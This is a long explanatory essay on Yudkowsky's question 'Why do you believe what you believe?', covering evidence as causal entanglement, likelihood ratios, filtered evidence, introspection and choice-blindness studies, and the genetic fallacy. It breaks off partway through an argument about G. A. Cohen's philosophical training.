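# "Why do you believe what you believe?": Yudkowsky's fundamental question of rationality

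## What the question asks and where it comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls "Why do you believe what you believe?" the fundamental question of rationality. People can ask it about any belief, including their own. He also words it "What do you think you know, and how do you think you know it?", and LessWrong lists the two wordings as alternatives. To answer it, a person describes how they came to hold the belief and checks whether the same process would have produced a different belief if the facts had been different.

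Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He works outside the universities. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a published journal referee report on one of his papers, a philosopher called him a celebrity in the "rationalist" community. The community grew around LessWrong, a discussion site Yudkowsky started in 2009. Its founding texts are the Sequences, several hundred short essays on reasoning that he wrote mostly between 2006 and 2009, and reading groups still work through them in order.

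One of those essays, *Quantum Non-Realism* (2008), shows what the question is for. It discusses the early history of quantum mechanics, when physicists had equations that predicted the frequency of each experimental result very precisely but didn't agree on what the equations described. A sensible physicist in that position might "shut up and calculate". Yudkowsky has Gallant, the well-behaved boy in an American children's comic strip, give this advice because he doesn't know what the equations mean, just that they seem to work. Five minutes later Goofus, the strip's badly behaved boy, gives a student the same advice but says the reason is that the equations don't mean anything. When the student asks how he knows, Goofus replies that Gallant told him.

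Gallant told him no such thing. Goofus has turned an admission of ignorance into a claim about the world without learning anything in between. Yudkowsky introduces the fundamental question here. For Goofus to have a good answer, somebody would have had to work out what an experiment should show if the equations had a meaning and what it should show if they had none, and then get the second result. Gallant can give that kind of answer for his own claims. He says that roughly half of the photons get through a certain series of polarization measurements because, in 100 trials, 53 were transmitted and 47 were absorbed.

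Yudkowsky also uses the essay to advocate the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. He writes as if the matter were settled, which many physicists would dispute, and a reader can fairly ask him how he knows. The point about Goofus holds whether or not many-worlds is correct, because it depends only on where Goofus got his claim.

### From shoelace to belief

Yudkowsky had explained what he means by evidence a year earlier, in *What is Evidence?* (2007). In his example, a man's shoelaces come untied in the street. Sunlight bounces off the laces, and some of it reaches his retinas, triggering nerve impulses that travel to the visual areas of his brain. His brain builds a three-dimensional model of the scene and recognizes an untied shoelace, so he believes that his shoelace is untied. Had it been tied, the light would have bounced off in a different pattern, and every later step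 would have differed, including his belief.

Yudkowsky calls this relation entanglement. Two things are entangled when they end up in correlated states because of links of cause and effect between them. He borrows the word from physics but doesn't use it in the physics sense. He defines evidence as an event entangled in this way with whatever one wants to know about.

A causal link isn't enough to make something evidence. Suppose a machine beeps whether someone enters winning or losing lottery numbers. Entering the numbers causes the beep, but the beep doesn't help distinguish winning numbers from losing ones. Similarly, a rock by the roadside is poor evidence of whether a shoelace is tied, because light from the lace leaves the rock in practically the same state either way. Photographic film changes with the light, so a photograph can itself serve as evidence.

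How much is a beep worth when the machine is better than that? In a follow-up essay, *How Much Evidence Does It Take?*, Yudkowsky imagines a box that always beeps for the winning combination and beeps for a losing one a quarter of the time. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here that is 1 divided by ¼, or 4 to 1. To use it, one multiplies:

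odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

In a raffle with one winning ticket and 20 losing ones, the odds that any given ticket wins are 1 to 20. A beep multiplies those odds by 4, raising them to 4 to 20, or 1 to 5. Counting tickets gives the same answer, since the box beeps for the winner and for about five of the losers. A beep from a second box, whose errors are independent of the first's, multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 4 to 5, which is slightly worse than an even chance.

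The starting odds matter as much as the evidence. Yudkowsky's example is a lottery with 131,115,985 possible combinations. Ten independent boxes that test the combinations have a combined likelihood ratio of more than a million to one, but more than a hundred losing combinations would still pass all ten for every winner. Someone can therefore have a reasonable causal explanation for a belief and still hold it far too strongly.

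The machine that beeps for everything has a likelihood ratio of 1, so its beep doesn't change the odds. In information theory, the beep and the winning numbers have zero mutual information, which means that learning about one doesn't change any probability about the other. In symbols, P(win and beep) = P(win) × P(beep), and likewise for the other combinations of win or loss with beep or silence. Yudkowsky adds that mutual information is relative to a person's present uncertainty, which matters for arithmetic. He also uses mutual information to explain what is wrong with blind faith. A belief that would be the same whatever its holder saw carries no information about its subject, and he compares its holder to someone whose retina stays in one state whatever light enters the eye.

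### The believer in the diagram

In *Stuff That Makes Stuff Happen* (2012), Yudkowsky reads the question more strictly, as a request for a causal model of how a brain came to mirror reality. A causal model is a diagram in which arrows between variables show what influences what. The variables with arrows into a given variable, together with background influences left out of the diagram, determine its value. In one of his made-up examples, how much people exercise depends on their weight, the time they spend online, and background influences that might include a taste for jogging.

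The remainders have to be independent of one another, a requirement statisticians call the causal Markov condition. If two variables correlate more than the diagram allows, the diagram is missing something. The direct repairs are to draw an arrow between the two variables, in either direction, or to add a new variable with arrows to both.

Yudkowsky then adds the believer to the diagram. Expecting a belief to be true means expecting it to correlate with a fact, so one of those repairs has to describe how the two came to match. He gives the example of an imagined opponent who claims his cousin is psychic and can name a card from his deck before looking at it. The opponent insists that there is no mechanism, so science can't explain it. But if the cousin's answers do match the cards, the diagram needs arrows that account for the match.

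The card may cause the answer, as it would if the cousin could see a mark on its back. The shoelace case and most ordinary perception also work this way. The answer may instead cause the card, as when a conjuror decides on the queen of hearts and then makes the volunteer draw it. Similarly, a bank can fail because enough of its depositors believe it will. Or a third thing may cause both the card and the answer. Yudkowsky suggests aliens who choose the card and tell the cousin by telepathy, though a confederate who stacked the deck and told the cousin the order would be enough.

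Knowledge of the future is possible because a belief and a future event can share a cause. Tomorrow's sunrise can't have caused anyone's belief today, because, as Yudkowsky notes in *Causal Reference*, causation runs only from past to future. But the Earth's rotation up to now is a cause of tomorrow's sunrise, and through thousands of earlier mornings it is also a cause of the belief that the sun will rise. The inference depends on laws that stay the same from day to day. Likewise, this evening's air pressure causes both a weather forecast and the rain it predicts. If no such common cause is available, as with a belief about the exact date AI will arrive (Yudkowsky's example), something else must have produced the belief.

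In a comment under the essay, Yudkowsky says the mathematics is standard, but that he hadn't seen anyone else use the Markov condition to argue against claims to know something without any causal connection to it.

Two qualifications seem necessary. A belief can be true by luck, with no arrow connecting it to the fact. Yudkowsky allows for this in another 2007 essay, *How to Convince Me That 2 + 2 = 3*, but argues that coincidence stops being a serious explanation once a belief has any complexity, because there are too many ways to be wrong. Selection is a bigger problem. If the cousin shows people only recordings of the sessions that went well, the answers will match the cards in every session they see, though neither influenced the other and nothing caused both. A full causal model therefore has to include how the evidence reached the person judging it.

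### Bob, Alice and the Mayor

People learn most of what they know from others. Yudkowsky treats testimony as an extension of the same chain. If a man says over the phone that his shoelaces are untied, his friend's belief becomes entangled with the shoelaces too, as long as the man speaks honestly and the friend has reason to think so. Yudkowsky is therefore suspicious of people who say they believe something for private reasons that nobody else could share.

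Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong contributor, designed a computer game about tracing chains of testimony, which are easily distorted. In *The Fundamental Question* (2013), he describes a player who hears from Bob that there will be an assassination attempt in Market Square tomorrow. When the player asks how he knows, Bob says Alice told him. Alice is confused and says she told Bob only that something big would happen in the square, which she had heard from the Mayor. Bob seems to have added the assassination, but Alice may instead have a grudge against him and want him to look unreliable. The player's evidence fits both stories. The game draws the network of who told what to whom and lets the player see what would follow if either story were true. The network also includes the player's gut feelings, labelled "your brain", as another source whose reliability the player has to work out.

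Another of Sotala's examples shows why the shape of the network matters. Many characters tell the player that armies of vampire bats move about at full moon. The claim looks solid until it emerges that they all watched the same nature documentary a few weeks ago. Suppose each witness's word is worth 4 to 1. Under the odds rule, ten independent witnesses would multiply to more than a million to one, like the ten boxes. Ten people who repeat the documentary are worth no more than the documentary, so if that is worth 4 to 1, so are all ten together. Nobody has lied, and each of them could honestly answer "how do you know?" The player finds the error only by following every chain back until the chains meet.

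Sotala proposed a design and said he wasn't sure it could be made to work. It illustrates something the shoelace example can't, because that example has only one path from the fact to the belief.

### What would 2 + 2 = 4 have to cause?

All of this assumes that the fact can take part in cause and effect. Numbers can't, because they have no location, nothing happens to them, and they don't emit photons. The likelihood ratio is also hard to apply, since it requires the probability that people would believe 2 + 2 = 4 if it were false, and nobody can describe a situation in which it is false.

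A reader named Cihan Baran raised this almost at once, under *What is Evidence?*. Baran could not conceive of a situation that would make 2 + 2 = 4 false, and so suggested that the belief might be unconditional. Yudkowsky replied with *How to Convince Me That 2 + 2 = 3*. He writes that he can't conceive of such a situation either, but can easily imagine one that would change his mind. He gets up one morning, puts two earplugs down beside two others, and sees three, though none has vanished. He also gets 3 when he pictures the sum in his head, and his pocket calculator and Google both give 3. He would conclude that he had misremembered 2 + 2 = 4, perhaps because of some neurological accident. He now believes the answer is 4 because of the same kinds of evidence, from objects, mental pictures and other people.

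That answers Baran's point about unconditional belief, but it does less to resolve the original difficulty, which was whether the evidence depends on the arithmetical fact. The earplug story shows that Yudkowsky's belief responds to evidence. In the story, though, 2 + 2 would still be 4, and he would have come to believe something false.

His fuller answer came in November 2012, in *Logical Pinpointing*, a dialogue with an imaginary logician who has never heard of numbers. The logician has to be told the axioms of arithmetic. Zero is a number. Every number has a successor, the next one along, and no two numbers share a successor. Zero is the only number that isn't a successor. Any property that belongs to zero, and passes from each number to its successor, belongs to every number; this excludes extra chains that never connect to zero. In Yudkowsky's account, these axioms specify which subject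 is under discussion. They fix one structure, and 2 + 2 = 4 holds in it. If S means "the successor of", then 2 is SS0. Addition follows two rules, x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y), so SS0 + SS0 = S(SS0 + S0) = SS(SS0 + 0) = SSSS0, which is 4.

Beliefs about numbers can still have physical causes, because some physical things obey the axioms. Apples in a bowl do as long as nobody removes one, but clouds don't, since two of them can merge into one. Yudkowsky claims that people learn everything they know about numbers by observing things that behave as the axioms require, whether apples, calculators or their own brains at work. Those things cause the beliefs, so the number 4 itself doesn't have to cause them.

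Yudkowsky had also tried a bolder idea in an earlier essay, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. In its example, one calculator on Mars and another on Venus compute 123 × 456. Somebody who knows the exact starting state of both machines, but hasn't done the multiplication, is unsure what either will display but quite sure that the displays will agree. A physical common cause can't account for that expectation, because this person already knows all the physical causes. Yudkowsky concludes that the diagram needs an extra, "cause-like" node for the unknown answer. The discussion under *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* adds calculators that make mistakes. If two show 17 and one shows 18, the right answer is probably 17, just as if the answer had caused the displays. The remark about present uncertainty applies here, because a calculator's display gives someone who hasn't done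 the multiplication information about a fact that could never have been otherwise. The extra node represents what that person doesn't know yet and doesn't imply that the number 56,088 is a physical event.

Philosophers have argued over a similar difficulty since Paul Benacerraf's 1973 paper "Mathematical Truth". As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Benacerraf Problem of Mathematical Truth and Knowledge* explains, if mathematical sentences mean what they appear to mean, they are about abstract objects, and if knowledge requires causal contact with its objects, nobody knows any mathematics. Clarke-Doane (2016) reports in *What Is the Benacerraf Problem?* that philosophers have since rejected the causal requirement almost universally, partly because it also fails for general truths and for events far away in space and time. Yudkowsky's version is less strict. It requires only a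 common cause, and stable laws let people apply what they learn here to other places and times, though mathematics remains the hard case for it.

Hartry Field restated the problem without causation, asking for an explanation of how mathematical beliefs come to be reliable. Clarke-Doane examines what such an explanation would have to show. One candidate is that people could not easily have reached false beliefs by the methods they used. This could fail if the truths could easily have been different while the beliefs stayed the same, or the reverse. If mathematical truths could not easily have been different, the only remaining danger is that the beliefs could have been. Clarke-Doane thinks there is a promising, though speculative, case that evolution made the core beliefs more or less inevitable. *The reality of Field's epistemological challenge to platonism* (2017) argues in reply that he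 has misunderstood Field. The distinction is still useful here, because "Would I have believed otherwise if the facts had been otherwise?" has no clear sense for 2 + 2 = 4, but "Could I easily have believed something else?" does, and a person can check it by repeating the calculation or counting apples.

Yudkowsky's answer suffices for anyone who wants to know why they trust a sum and how they might catch a mistake in it, but it is weaker as an account of what makes the sum true. The economist Steven Landsburg, as quoted in *[LINK] Steven Landsburg "Accounting for Numbers"*, objected that the axiom about all properties belongs to second-order logic, where one must grasp meanings before drawing any inferences, so Yudkowsky has only exchanged the problem of accounting for numbers for the problem of accounting for sets. Yudkowsky also leaves a question open at the end of the dialogue, where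 the logician asks why 2 + 2 comes out the same each time and admits to having no sensible way to think about it. The strict reading of 2012 therefore holds for beliefs about things that happen, but it needs an amendment for mathematics. The causal account covers the apples, the calculators and the brain, but we have to take their agreement with the axioms as given.

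## Beliefs settled before the arguments

People defend their beliefs with arguments, but often those arguments had no part in producing the beliefs. Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line* (2007) is about how much weight such arguments deserve. In its parable, two sealed boxes are up for auction, and exactly one contains a diamond. The boxes bear signs that are informative but not perfectly reliable. For example, boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty ones to have a blue stamp, and perhaps no diamond box is ever shiny. The owner of box B outbids the owner of box A to hire a clever arguer. The arguer writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with signs that favour B, leaving out any that favour A. A curious person instead lists all the signs on both boxes, works out the probabilities, and only then writes at the bottom that B has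 an 85% chance of containing the diamond.

The two sheets may look much alike, but if the boxes had shown different signs, the curious inquirer would have written a different number. The arguer would have written the same conclusion, because the bidding decided it. The arguer's conclusion is therefore evidence about which owner paid more. It is evidence about where the diamond is only if the bids were connected to the diamond's location, as they would be if owners with promising boxes tended to bid higher.

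Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine many worlds in which an arguer has written "box B". The diamond is in box A in some share of these worlds, and that share stays the same while the arguer fills in the rest of the page, because neither the written answer nor the diamond's location changes.

Rationalization is choosing a conclusion first and then collecting arguments for it, and people do it even when no one has hired them to argue for a side. In Yudkowsky's example, a driver hears the brakes squeal, doesn't want to pay for new ones, and looks for reasons why the car might be fine. However good those reasons are, the driver's chance of surviving depends on the rule the driver actually followed, "Never repair anything expensive".

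Yudkowsky meant this as a caution about one's own thinking. Someone who wants to keep their opinions can always dismiss an opponent as a clever arguer, but that dismissal is also a clever argument. Even if the cleverest arguer in the world points out that the sun is shining, it is probably still daytime.

### What a blue stamp is worth

A day later, in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky considered whether a buyer should take into account an arguer's truthful report of a blue stamp on box B. The buyer can't inspect the boxes and has to rely on an arguer who must tell the truth but may leave things out. LessWrong's page on *Filtered Evidence* defines the term as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. If the arguer had enough signs to choose from, a buyer who took every such fact at face value would end up believing whatever the arguer liked.

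Suppose a blue stamp appears on 80% of boxes with a diamond and 40% of empty ones, and the buyer starts at even odds.

- **The buyer sees a stamp on B.** The likelihood ratio is 80 to 40, or 2 to 1, so the probability that B has the diamond rises to two thirds.
- **The buyer hears only the arguer's conclusion.** If the hiring had nothing to do with the contents, the ratio is 1 to 1 and the probability stays at one half.
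- **The arguer would have mentioned a stamp on B, but doesn't.** The stamp is missing from 20% of diamond boxes and 60% of empty ones. The ratio is 1 to 3, and the probability falls to one quarter.

If the buyer knows how the arguer chooses what to mention, the arguer can't raise the buyer's probability on average. Box B has a stamp 60% of the time, and hearing about it raises the buyer's probability to two thirds. The other 40% of the time, the arguer's silence lowers it to one quarter. The average is 0.6 × ⅔ + 0.4 × ¼ = 0.5, the same as the buyer's starting probability.

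An arguer working for B would never mention a stamp on box A, so the buyer learns nothing when the arguer doesn't mention one. The arguer's true statement about B is compatible with A having a stamp or not. If the buyer could look and found that A had a stamp too, the two stamps would cancel out and the odds would return to even. If A had none, the odds in favour of B would rise to 6 to 1, assuming the boxes get their stamps independently.

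Yudkowsky's example uses a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Somebody flips it ten times and reports that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says the right conclusion could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. Zack M. Davis returned to this coin in a follow-up about selective reporting, *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (2019).

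Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. If the speaker picked those three flips before seeing any results, the report multiplies the odds by 8. If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the same report divides the odds by 16. If the speaker always names three heads, chosen at random from however many there were, the report reveals only that there were at least three. That is nearly certain if the coin favours heads and about 70% likely if it favours tails, so the report multiplies the odds by only about 1.4.

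The Monty Hall problem works the same way. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides $100,000, and the host opens door 2 to reveal an empty room. Whether the contestant should switch to door 3 depends on the host's rule for opening doors, even though the contestant sees the same empty room under each rule. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant didn't pick, the contestant should switch. If the host always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely to hide the money. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the money, the contestant should stay with door 1.

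*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an informed sender tries to influence a receiver by disclosing verifiable evidence picked from a larger pool. Senders did select what they disclosed, and the results confirmed the theory's main qualitative predictions.

One remedy is to hear from a second arguer. Courts rely on this, since the prosecution and the defence each have a motive to present what the other would leave out. Yudkowsky thinks two opposed arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two boxes to choose between, but he is less hopeful about questions with many sides or an answer that neither party has thought of.

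He also warns against ignoring an argument merely because somebody filtered it. A person who finds an argument irritating has usually taken a side already and knows that side's best points. They have no reason to think the arguer is hiding more evidence for that side, so the blue stamp still counts. Someone who is new to a question and has heard only one side should be more careful. This seems right for old public controversies, but people can also take a side early, stop reading, and wrongly assume they know the case.

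### Conclusions that come first anyway

In *Against the Bottom Line*, the LessWrong user gRR objected to the parable. gRR took its lesson to be that a rationalist should never start with a conclusion and then fill in the arguments, and replied that nobody can think that way. When gRR argues, the conclusion always comes first, by intuition, through a process usually closed to introspection. gRR then looks for a chain of reasoning to support it, checks the chain and throws out whatever is defective. Without a conclusion to aim at, the argument would have no direction. gRR thinks the real damage happens during the checking, when people stop too early because they like the result, or repair the arguments for their favourite conclusion but not for its rivals.

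A commenter replied that writing the conclusion first isn't cheating. Some method selected that conclusion, whether physics, the car's manual, a mother's advice or a Ouija board, and one can ask how often that method gives good results. If the person then explores arguments for and against the conclusion, and sometimes rejects it, the method hasn't finished running, and the conclusion isn't the bottom line while the person is still willing to erase it. gRR accepted this but complained that it was a liberal reading of what Yudkowsky had written. The complaint has some merit, since the arguer in the parable writes the conclusion in permanent ink, while most people can still change theirs.

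Almost everyone feels willing to change their mind, so how often they change it is better evidence of willingness. When another commenter asked gRR how often those intuitive conclusions turned out to be faulty, gRR answered "Too frequently for comfort" and reported trusting the intuition less as a result. Someone who had never had to erase a conclusion would have more reason to worry than gRR.

Other commenters described ways to keep a conclusion open while weighing the arguments. One suggested noticing a conclusion before committing to it, writing down the alternatives, and building a case for each. Another had faced a hard decision, picked an option more or less at random, and defended it for hours against imagined family and colleagues. When that proved too difficult, the commenter tried the other option, found it easier to defend, and switched. The commenter noticed that arguing with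 imagined relatives pushes a person towards the least shameful choice, which may not be the best one.

Mathematics is the hardest case for the idea that it matters whether a conclusion came before the arguments for it. A proof is no less correct because the person who found it badly wanted the theorem to be true.

A clever arguer can make a plausible case for either box, but nobody can find a valid proof of a false theorem, however much they want one. A proof therefore settles the matter for anyone able to check it. One commenter added that a failed search is evidence too. If Bob looks for a proof and doesn't find one, his listener should become less confident in the theorem. How much less depends on how likely Bob was to find a proof if the theorem was true, so the drop may be very small for a hard theorem.

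Bob chose which theorem to work on because of a wish, but his listener can decide whether to believe it by checking the proof. Arguments from biased people can therefore still be useful. Under the parable, their conclusions are worthless as evidence if the facts had no influence on them, but the listener can still assess any facts they offer. How much the listener can learn from those facts depends on how easily someone could have made an equally good case for the opposite conclusion.

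### Can people see what caused their beliefs?

gRR's remark that intuition is closed to introspection is a bigger problem for the fundamental question than for the parable. The parable requires only that some process produced the conclusion, whereas the question asks the person to describe it.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often can't identify what caused their judgments. In one study, presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

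In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Eight such cues raised the average frequency of the target answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the word pairs, but explained their answers by saying Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. Some of them may have been right, since about half of those who gave a target answer would presumably have given it without the cue.

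People also named causes that made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The omission had no detectable effect on how moving the students found the extract, yet 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect.

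That agreement is good evidence for Nisbett and Wilson's view that people explain their own judgments as an onlooker would, by applying a general theory of what tends to influence people, rather than by observing the causes in their own minds. These explanations are correct when the real cause is conspicuous and plausible, and wrong when it is something like the position of a stocking.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged the limits of their evidence. They had deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, though they were no better than their participants at predicting what would have an effect. Some people may have denied the position effect to avoid looking foolish. The studies also can't show that introspection never works, and according to Wikipedia's article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson said in 2002 that the 1977 claims had gone too far. *Telling Just What We Know*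 (2025) makes the more philosophical objection that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself, which is what introspection is supposed to reveal. This objection may rescue introspection, but it does little to help someone answer the fundamental question, which is about causes.

### The swapped photographs

Comparing groups can't show that any particular person's explanation was false, but Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to do so in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

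Participants noticed the swap at the time in 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Even when their later remarks are included, they detected no more than 26% of the swaps. They explained the choices they hadn't made with as much detail, emotion and confidence as the ones they had. Some cited features that only the substituted face had, which can't have been why they made their original choice. Others described the face they had originally picked, so at least some of the original reasons had survived. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

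Later experiments found similar effects in other settings. The textbook chapter *Thinking and Intelligence* describes a replication with participants of Asian descent. It also describes a pre-election poll in which researchers secretly reversed people's answers, and many then defended the reversed views. McLaughlin and Somerville tested financial decisions in *Choice blindness in financial decision making* (2013). Even among responses that showed no sign of detecting the swap, 62% kept to the person's initial preference, and only 20% implied a significant change.

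In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues tested whether people who don't report a swapped choice have noticed it anyway. They ran the task on a computer, swapped eight choices per person, and afterwards asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs. They reported 56% of the swaps at the time, and later identified 115 of the 138 they hadn't reported. Their pupils also widened at unreported swaps, as pupils do when people are surprised. Of the ten participants who never reported a swap, nine had assumed the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight admitted making up reasons for choosing the pictures in front of them.

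The second experiment used black-and-white faces, as Johansson and colleagues had, and its results were less clear. The 23 participants later identified only 20 of 68 unreported swaps, and they wrongly picked out about two unswapped pairs each. Some may have worked out which pairs were swapped only after learning of the trick. Their pupils widened at unreported swaps here too. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not fully apply to experiments with sleight of hand. The 13% figure still probably overstates how blind people are to their own choices. But participants who knew they hadn't chosen a picture still gave reasons for choosing it, which is a problem for anyone who has to rely on other people's explanations.

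*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) also provides more direct evidence in favour of introspection. In five studies, people chose between options with several attributes, such as homes to rent, and then reported how they thought they had chosen. The researchers used computational models to infer the process from the choices and compared it with the reports. Morris describes the work as evidence that people can introspect on how they choose. The conditions were favourable, since participants knew which attributes they were comparing, whereas Nisbett and Wilson had looked for influences that nobody would suspect.

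### Does asking help?

Yudkowsky replied in 2012 that people who are rationalizing often have no ready account of how they know something. Someone may have a dozen reasons why a claim is true and still hesitate when asked how they found out. That hesitation is informative even if they can't see what went on in their head.

The experiments are some evidence against this, because participants rarely seemed unable to give a reason. But the researchers mostly asked why people had chosen or liked something. "I like the box" is an acceptable answer to that, but it doesn't explain how somebody knows a fact. A shopper who had to say how they knew that the right-hand stockings were better made would have to point to something about the stockings, and could then look for it in the other three pairs. Even if they never learned that position had influenced them, they could find out that their reason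 was no good. The question is more useful when people answer it by checking the evidence again than by searching their memories.

None of these experiments tested that directly, which would mean asking people how they know a factual claim and measuring whether their answers become more accurate. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2018) tested a related question, whether a warning helps people catch a swap after identifying someone. Warned participants caught swaps sooner, but they didn't catch more of them.

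## When a belief's origin counts against it

Answering the fundamental question requires looking at where a belief came from, but logic textbooks warn against treating a belief's origin as if it settled whether the belief is true. They call this the genetic fallacy. A confused reader of Yudkowsky's *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008) commented that "why do you believe what you believe?" no longer seemed to be the central question of rationality.

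Yudkowsky finds the genetic fallacy strange at first sight, because if the causes of a belief don't determine how reliable it is, it's hard to see what could. People who take advice from the chess computer Deep Blue can't check its moves themselves, but they trust it because they understand how its code searches through possible continuations. Yet the chemist Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, and that is no reason to doubt it today.

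The two cases are compatible because what first caused a belief may differ from what supports it now. The dream explains how Kekulé came to think of a ring. Chemists have since done experiments that would have come out differently if benzene had another structure, and Yudkowsky says it wouldn't matter now if the idea had come from a fraudulent spiritualist. A chemist who asks "Why do I believe this?" should answer with the experiments, which are also causes of the belief, though later ones than the dream.

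The odds rule shows how much the later evidence matters. Suppose someone gives a claim even odds, then hears it from a trusted source whose word favours it by 4 to 1. The probability rises to 80%. If the source turns out to have been guessing, the factor of 4 disappears and the probability returns to 50%. Now suppose there are also experiments, independent of the source, that favour the claim by 100 to 1. Together with the source they give odds of 400 to 1, or 99.8%. Learning that the source was guessing then lowers the odds to 100 to 1, or 99.0%, a drop of less than one percentage point instead of 30.

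Discrediting the source doesn't push the probability below 50%. Klement argued in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002) that even a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is right half the time. Learning that a belief came from one removes a reason to hold it but gives no reason to think it false. To show that the belief is probably false, a critic would need to show that its source is anti-reliable, meaning that it produces more false beliefs than true ones. If the source were four times as likely to produce the belief when it was false as when it was true, a 50% probability would fall to 20%. Klement thinks such sources are rare, though he makes an exception for teenagers determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe.

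### Ideas that outlive their source

The calculation assumes that people correct a belief when they stop trusting its source. Yudkowsky thinks they often don't, which is why origins matter more for humans than for a perfect reasoner. His example is people who grew up believing in the Bible, later decided that God didn't write it, and still think it is full of indispensable ethical wisdom. He thinks they should doubt every belief they took from the Bible, but not simply adopt the opposite. Someone who rejects a source but finds that all its suggestions were right anyway should be extremely suspicious.

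One commenter stopped trusting a long-time friend who turned out to be a compulsive liar. But the commenter already took some of the friend's stories as fact, had forgotten where they came from, and was somewhat embarrassed after repeating them.

People who forget where a belief came from can still have reason to trust it. Klement imagines being sure that the 2004 Olympics will be in Athens without remembering how he learned it. He argues that people can sometimes infer that a belief is true from the best explanation of why they hold it. If he most likely picked up the Athens belief from the news, he has some reason to think it's true.

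The cryptographer Hal Finney suggested the name "genetic heuristic" for the legitimate use of a belief's origins in judging it, and Yudkowsky adopted it. Yudkowsky advises people to doubt beliefs that came from a discredited source, but also to be wary of accusations about the origins of beliefs they dislike, especially when the other side has offered reasons that don't depend on anyone's authority. One traditional example of the genetic fallacy is "Flight is a religious idea, so the Wright Brothers must be liars." Yudkowsky also warns that nobody can learn much about a technical question by psychoanalysing the people on each side of it.

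Another commenter thought this gave origins too little weight. In the commenter's example, a drug company's scientist tests for the side effect most likely to rule out a drug and doesn't find it. Because the company wants to show that the drug is safe, almost all the effort goes into that side effect, and nobody thinks much about others. The scientist's report is in effect filtered evidence, even though everyone involved is honest.

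### Outweighing a source and screening it off

In the benzene calculation, the source's factor of 4 counted but hardly changed the result, because the experiments outweighed it. Sometimes a source stops counting altogether, which Yudkowsky explains in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) with a garden sprinkler. The sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and while it runs there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, whether or not they also know that it is night. Night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler, so knowing whether the sprinkler is on makes the night irrelevant, or "screens it off".

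Expert opinion can work the same way. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts come to believe it because of those arguments. Once the argument is known, the expert's opinion adds no further evidence, so P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument). If the trusted source believed the claim only because of the experiments, a person who reads the experiments should multiply the odds by 100, not by 400. The result is 100 to 1 whether the source is a famous chemist or a fraud, so discrediting the source doesn't change the odds.

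Yudkowsky contrasts Barry, a famous geologist, with Charles, a teenage delinquent. If each simply asserts something surprising about rocks, the listener should trust Barry far more. If both present equally good technical cases and their references check out, Barry has at best a slight advantage. He keeps some advantage because an expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument omits, and because judging a step in an argument may take intuitions that come only with decades of experience. This assumes the listener can follow the arguments, since someone who can't is still relying on authority, however many details they hear.

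### Oxford and Harvard

That last condition causes trouble in philosophy. In 1961 G. A. Cohen, later a well-known political philosopher, chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He came to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates statements that are true because of their meaning, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", from statements whose truth also depends on how the world is. He was later disturbed to notice that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it.

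*Indoctrination Anxiety and the Etiology of Belief* (DiPaolo and Simpson, 2016) calls the objection "you only believe that because of your upbringing" an etiological challenge. People usually state only the causal claim. The full challenge to Cohen has five premises.

1. If Cohen had gone to Harvard, he would probably have rejected the distinction.
2. Students at both universities knew the same arguments.
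3. Where somebody studied has no bearing on whether the distinction is sound.
4. Setting this dispute aside, Cohen has no reason to think that Oxford trained philosophers better than Harvard did.
5. The distinction is either sound or not, so one group is wrong.

Cohen therefore has reason to think that the mistake may be his, and he should be less confident.

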